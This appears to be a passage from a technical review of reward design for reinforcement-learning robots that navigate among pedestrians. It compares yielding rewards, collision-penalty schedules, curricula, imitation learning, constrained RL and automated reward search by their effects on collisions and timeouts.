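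### Rewarding the robot for giving way

In the study of human legs, the robot also earns a reward for yielding. When someone is ahead of the robot and within 1.5 metres, the robot gains up to 0.1 per step if it has almost stopped, and loses points if it keeps moving. The closer the person, the larger the gain or loss.

Such a reward can encourage freezing. Whenever the person ahead is closer than 1.2 metres, stopping earns the robot more than the 0.02 it loses at each step. In one training scene, people stand in groups. With the published weights, a robot that stopped 0.75 metres from a group for all 500 steps would earn 25 for yielding and lose 10 for the steps and 9 for the timeout, a net gain of 6 without discounting. Reaching the goal earns more, so this would not be the best policy, but a robot could learn it and fail to improve further.

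The trained robots rarely timed out, although the tests used different scenes. With the same reward, the robot trained with PPO stopped in 32.4% of the time steps in which it should have yielded, compared with 14.8% for SAC and 5.2% for TQC. A conventional planner, which had no such reward, stopped in 64.5% of such steps but timed out in 20.1% of episodes. The researchers warn that a planner that freezes near people is counted as yielding. They didn't train a robot without the yielding reward, so the reward's effect on yielding and timeouts is unknown.

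### Collision penalties that grow with skill

The remedies so far change the reward for the whole of training. If the problem is that the robot collides too often early on, a designer could instead start with a small collision penalty and raise it as the robot improves. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for a timeout, trying to reach the goal is worthwhile as long as the penalty is below p/(1 − p), where p is the current success rate.

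| Success rate | Largest penalty at which trying still pays |
|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |

A schedule that stayed below these values would end with a strict penalty without ever making avoidance the better choice. It would also answer Knox and colleagues' objection to lenient rewards, since the final reward would be as strict as the designer wants. However, the robot would collide more often in simulation. An off-policy algorithm would also need to recalculate the rewards in its stored experience, or it would keep learning from old collisions with the old penalty.

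There is no direct evidence for such a schedule, but Rudin and colleagues did something similar with a different reward term. They rewarded their robot for moving toward the target, then removed this reward once the main task reward reached half its maximum, so it didn't restrict what the robot finally learned. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* also changes the weight of its shaping reward gradually during training, but neither group changed the collision penalty.

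### Starting with easier tasks

A curriculum keeps the reward the same and makes the early tasks easier. If an untrained robot reaches the goal in 20% of its attempts among ten people but in 60% among two, starting with two people can keep its success rate above the break-even probability until it has learned more.

Brito and colleagues gradually added agents during training. Pohland and colleagues raised the maximum unpredictability of their simulated people by 0.1 every 2,000 episodes. They found that training among erratic people from the start was difficult because the robot had to learn how people normally behave while also coping with random movements.

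In the study of human legs, the robot's success rate controls the curriculum. As the rate rises, the targets get farther away and harder scenes become available. The researchers smooth the rate and never return to an easier stage, to keep the training from switching back and forth. Never returning could be risky if a new scene pushed success below the break-even probability, because the robot might learn to avoid people before it adapted.

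None of these three studies tested the same robot without a curriculum. Sigal and colleagues did, and in one case their two-stage training reduced collisions but raised timeouts from zero to 13%, so starting with easier tasks doesn't guarantee that the robot keeps pursuing the goal.

### Learning from demonstrations first

Imitation can also get a robot past the early collisions, and the robot that Brito and colleagues trained may have needed it. Wang and colleagues tested whether their own robot needed it. They reconstructed how the person filming each video had moved and trained a robot to copy those movements, either as its only training or before PPO. Each version that used PPO trained with it for 30 million steps. The timeout rates in the table were calculated by subtraction.

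| Training | Success | Pedestrian collision | Obstacle collision | Timeout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO from scratch | 91.4% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Imitation only | 55.3% | 32.1% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Imitation, then PPO | 90.0% | 5.4% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

A robot trained only by imitation rarely timed out, because it had learned to keep walking, but it collided in more than 40% of episodes. A robot that only copies good routes never practises recovering from its own mistakes. The demonstrations were also imperfect. When the researchers moved the simulated robot along the recorded routes, it collided in 28% of episodes, partly because its body took up different space from the person's.

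Imitation before PPO brought no benefit, possibly because of the reward. With the progress reward, even a clumsy attempt earned about as much as standing still, so early collisions did not teach the robot to give up on the goal, which is the problem imitation would have prevented. A good start could matter much more under the stricter reward that Brito and colleagues used. This is a conjecture, because neither group tested imitation under both kinds of reward.

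The behavior of the simulated people mattered more than imitation. Wang and colleagues also trained a robot among social-force pedestrians, who reacted to it. When they tested it among the recorded pedestrians, it succeeded in only 75.6% of episodes and hit pedestrians in 21.1%. The robot trained among recorded pedestrians, who don't react, adapted much better to the other setting, with 93.4% success among social-force pedestrians. It also did better in Arena, a separate simulator with reactive people, where it succeeded in 81.2% of scenarios. Its training didn't make it give up on the goal. It timed out in 3.8% of the Arena scenarios, and its policy then reached the goal in 19 of 20 trials on a real four-legged robot.

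### Limiting collisions instead of pricing them

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer say how many collisions are acceptable, so there is no need to guess a penalty. The robot maximises its return J while keeping its expected collisions K below a limit L. A common way to train it is to maximise

J − λ(K − L)

and adjust λ along the way. When the robot collides too often, the algorithm raises λ, and when it collides less than the limit allows, the algorithm lowers λ again.

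A collision penalty λ that falls when the robot stops colliding could offer a way out of the early-collision trap. Suppose arriving is worth 1, and a beginner succeeds in 20% of its attempts and collides in the rest. An attempt then returns 0.2 − 0.8λ on average, which is negative once λ exceeds 0.25, so the robot starts avoiding people. Its collisions stop and λ falls, and below 0.25 the average return is positive again. With a fixed penalty above 0.25, it would stay negative. The robot must still make occasional attempts, or it won't discover that they have become worthwhile.

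A limit on collisions can also cause timeouts. If a trained robot collides in 10% of its crossings and the limit is 5% of episodes, it can cross in at most half of its episodes unless it becomes more skilful. It would then arrive in 45% of episodes, collide in 5% and time out in 50%. Similarly, the simulated hand that Mani and colleagues trained stopped moving under their strictest limit.

In *SoNIC*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply constrained learning to social navigation and add uncertainty estimates from adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the margin of error around predictions according to how accurate recent ones were. The robot receives these estimates as input, and the constraints use them to guide its behaviour. They also ran the method on a real robot. For any such method, the timeout rate is as important as the collision rate, because a robot that never sets off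 satisfies every limit on collisions.

### Learning the reward or searching for it

Designers can also set the weights from data. SocNavGym, a simulator for social navigation, offers a reward based on people's ratings. Such ratings can capture discomfort that a formula misses, but their effect depends on what people rate. Suppose they judge single moments and give 0.9 to a robot standing quietly in a corner and 0.6 to one moving through a crowd. Over a 200-step episode, the first robot would collect 180 points. The second would collect 36 in a 60-step crossing, so the reward for arriving would have to exceed 144 points for the crossing to score higher. This problem would be much smaller if people rated whole trips and knew where the robot was supposed to go.

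Zhao and colleagues use EvoNav to search for a reward automatically. A language model writes eight candidate rewards and improves them over ten rounds based on how well they rank stored trajectories. It then refines them over 16 rounds, in which a small A2C policy trains on each for only 8,000 steps. In the last three rounds, full policies train with PPO for 10 million steps. The middle stage may be especially useful against avoidance. A2C with little training timed out in OpenSocInt, so a reward that works under those conditions is probably easy to learn from.

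The researchers measured timeouts after each stage, in a simulator with up to 20 people who ignored the robot and sometimes changed their destinations.

| Reward | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Designed by hand | 89.35% | 7.88% | 2.77% |
| After ranking stored trajectories | 90.11% | 7.60% | 2.60% |
| After brief training | 92.93% | 5.85% | 1.35% |
| After full training | 93.22% | 4.47% | 2.31% |

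Most of the improvement came from fewer collisions. Timeouts fell by half after the middle stage, then rose again in the last stage as collisions fell further. According to the published procedure, the measures that guided these stages included the success rate but not separate rates for collisions and timeouts, so they did not directly favor one kind of failure over the other.

With the final reward, the share of time that the robot spent in places where people were about to walk also rose, from 4.2% to 7.7%. When people's behaviour was more regular, this share rose from 3.1% to 8.9%, while timeouts fell from 1.09% to 0.38%. The robot may therefore have reached the goal more often partly because it got in people's way more often.

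Zhao and colleagues estimate that the search costs $4.81, compared with $18.02 for CARD, an earlier method that trains a full policy for every candidate that passes a first check.

An automatic search still needs a sound test of which rewards are good, as the starting reward printed in the paper shows. It gives 10 points for reaching the target and −20 for a collision. At other steps it is meant to reward progress, but the code takes the robot's distance from its *starting point*, subtracts the length of its last step and doubles the result. Read literally, this gives a robot standing still five metres from its start 10 points per step, as much as for reaching the target, even if it went the wrong way. This may be only a slip in the printed code. The first stage of the search should catch such a reward, because it ranks rewards first by success and progress.
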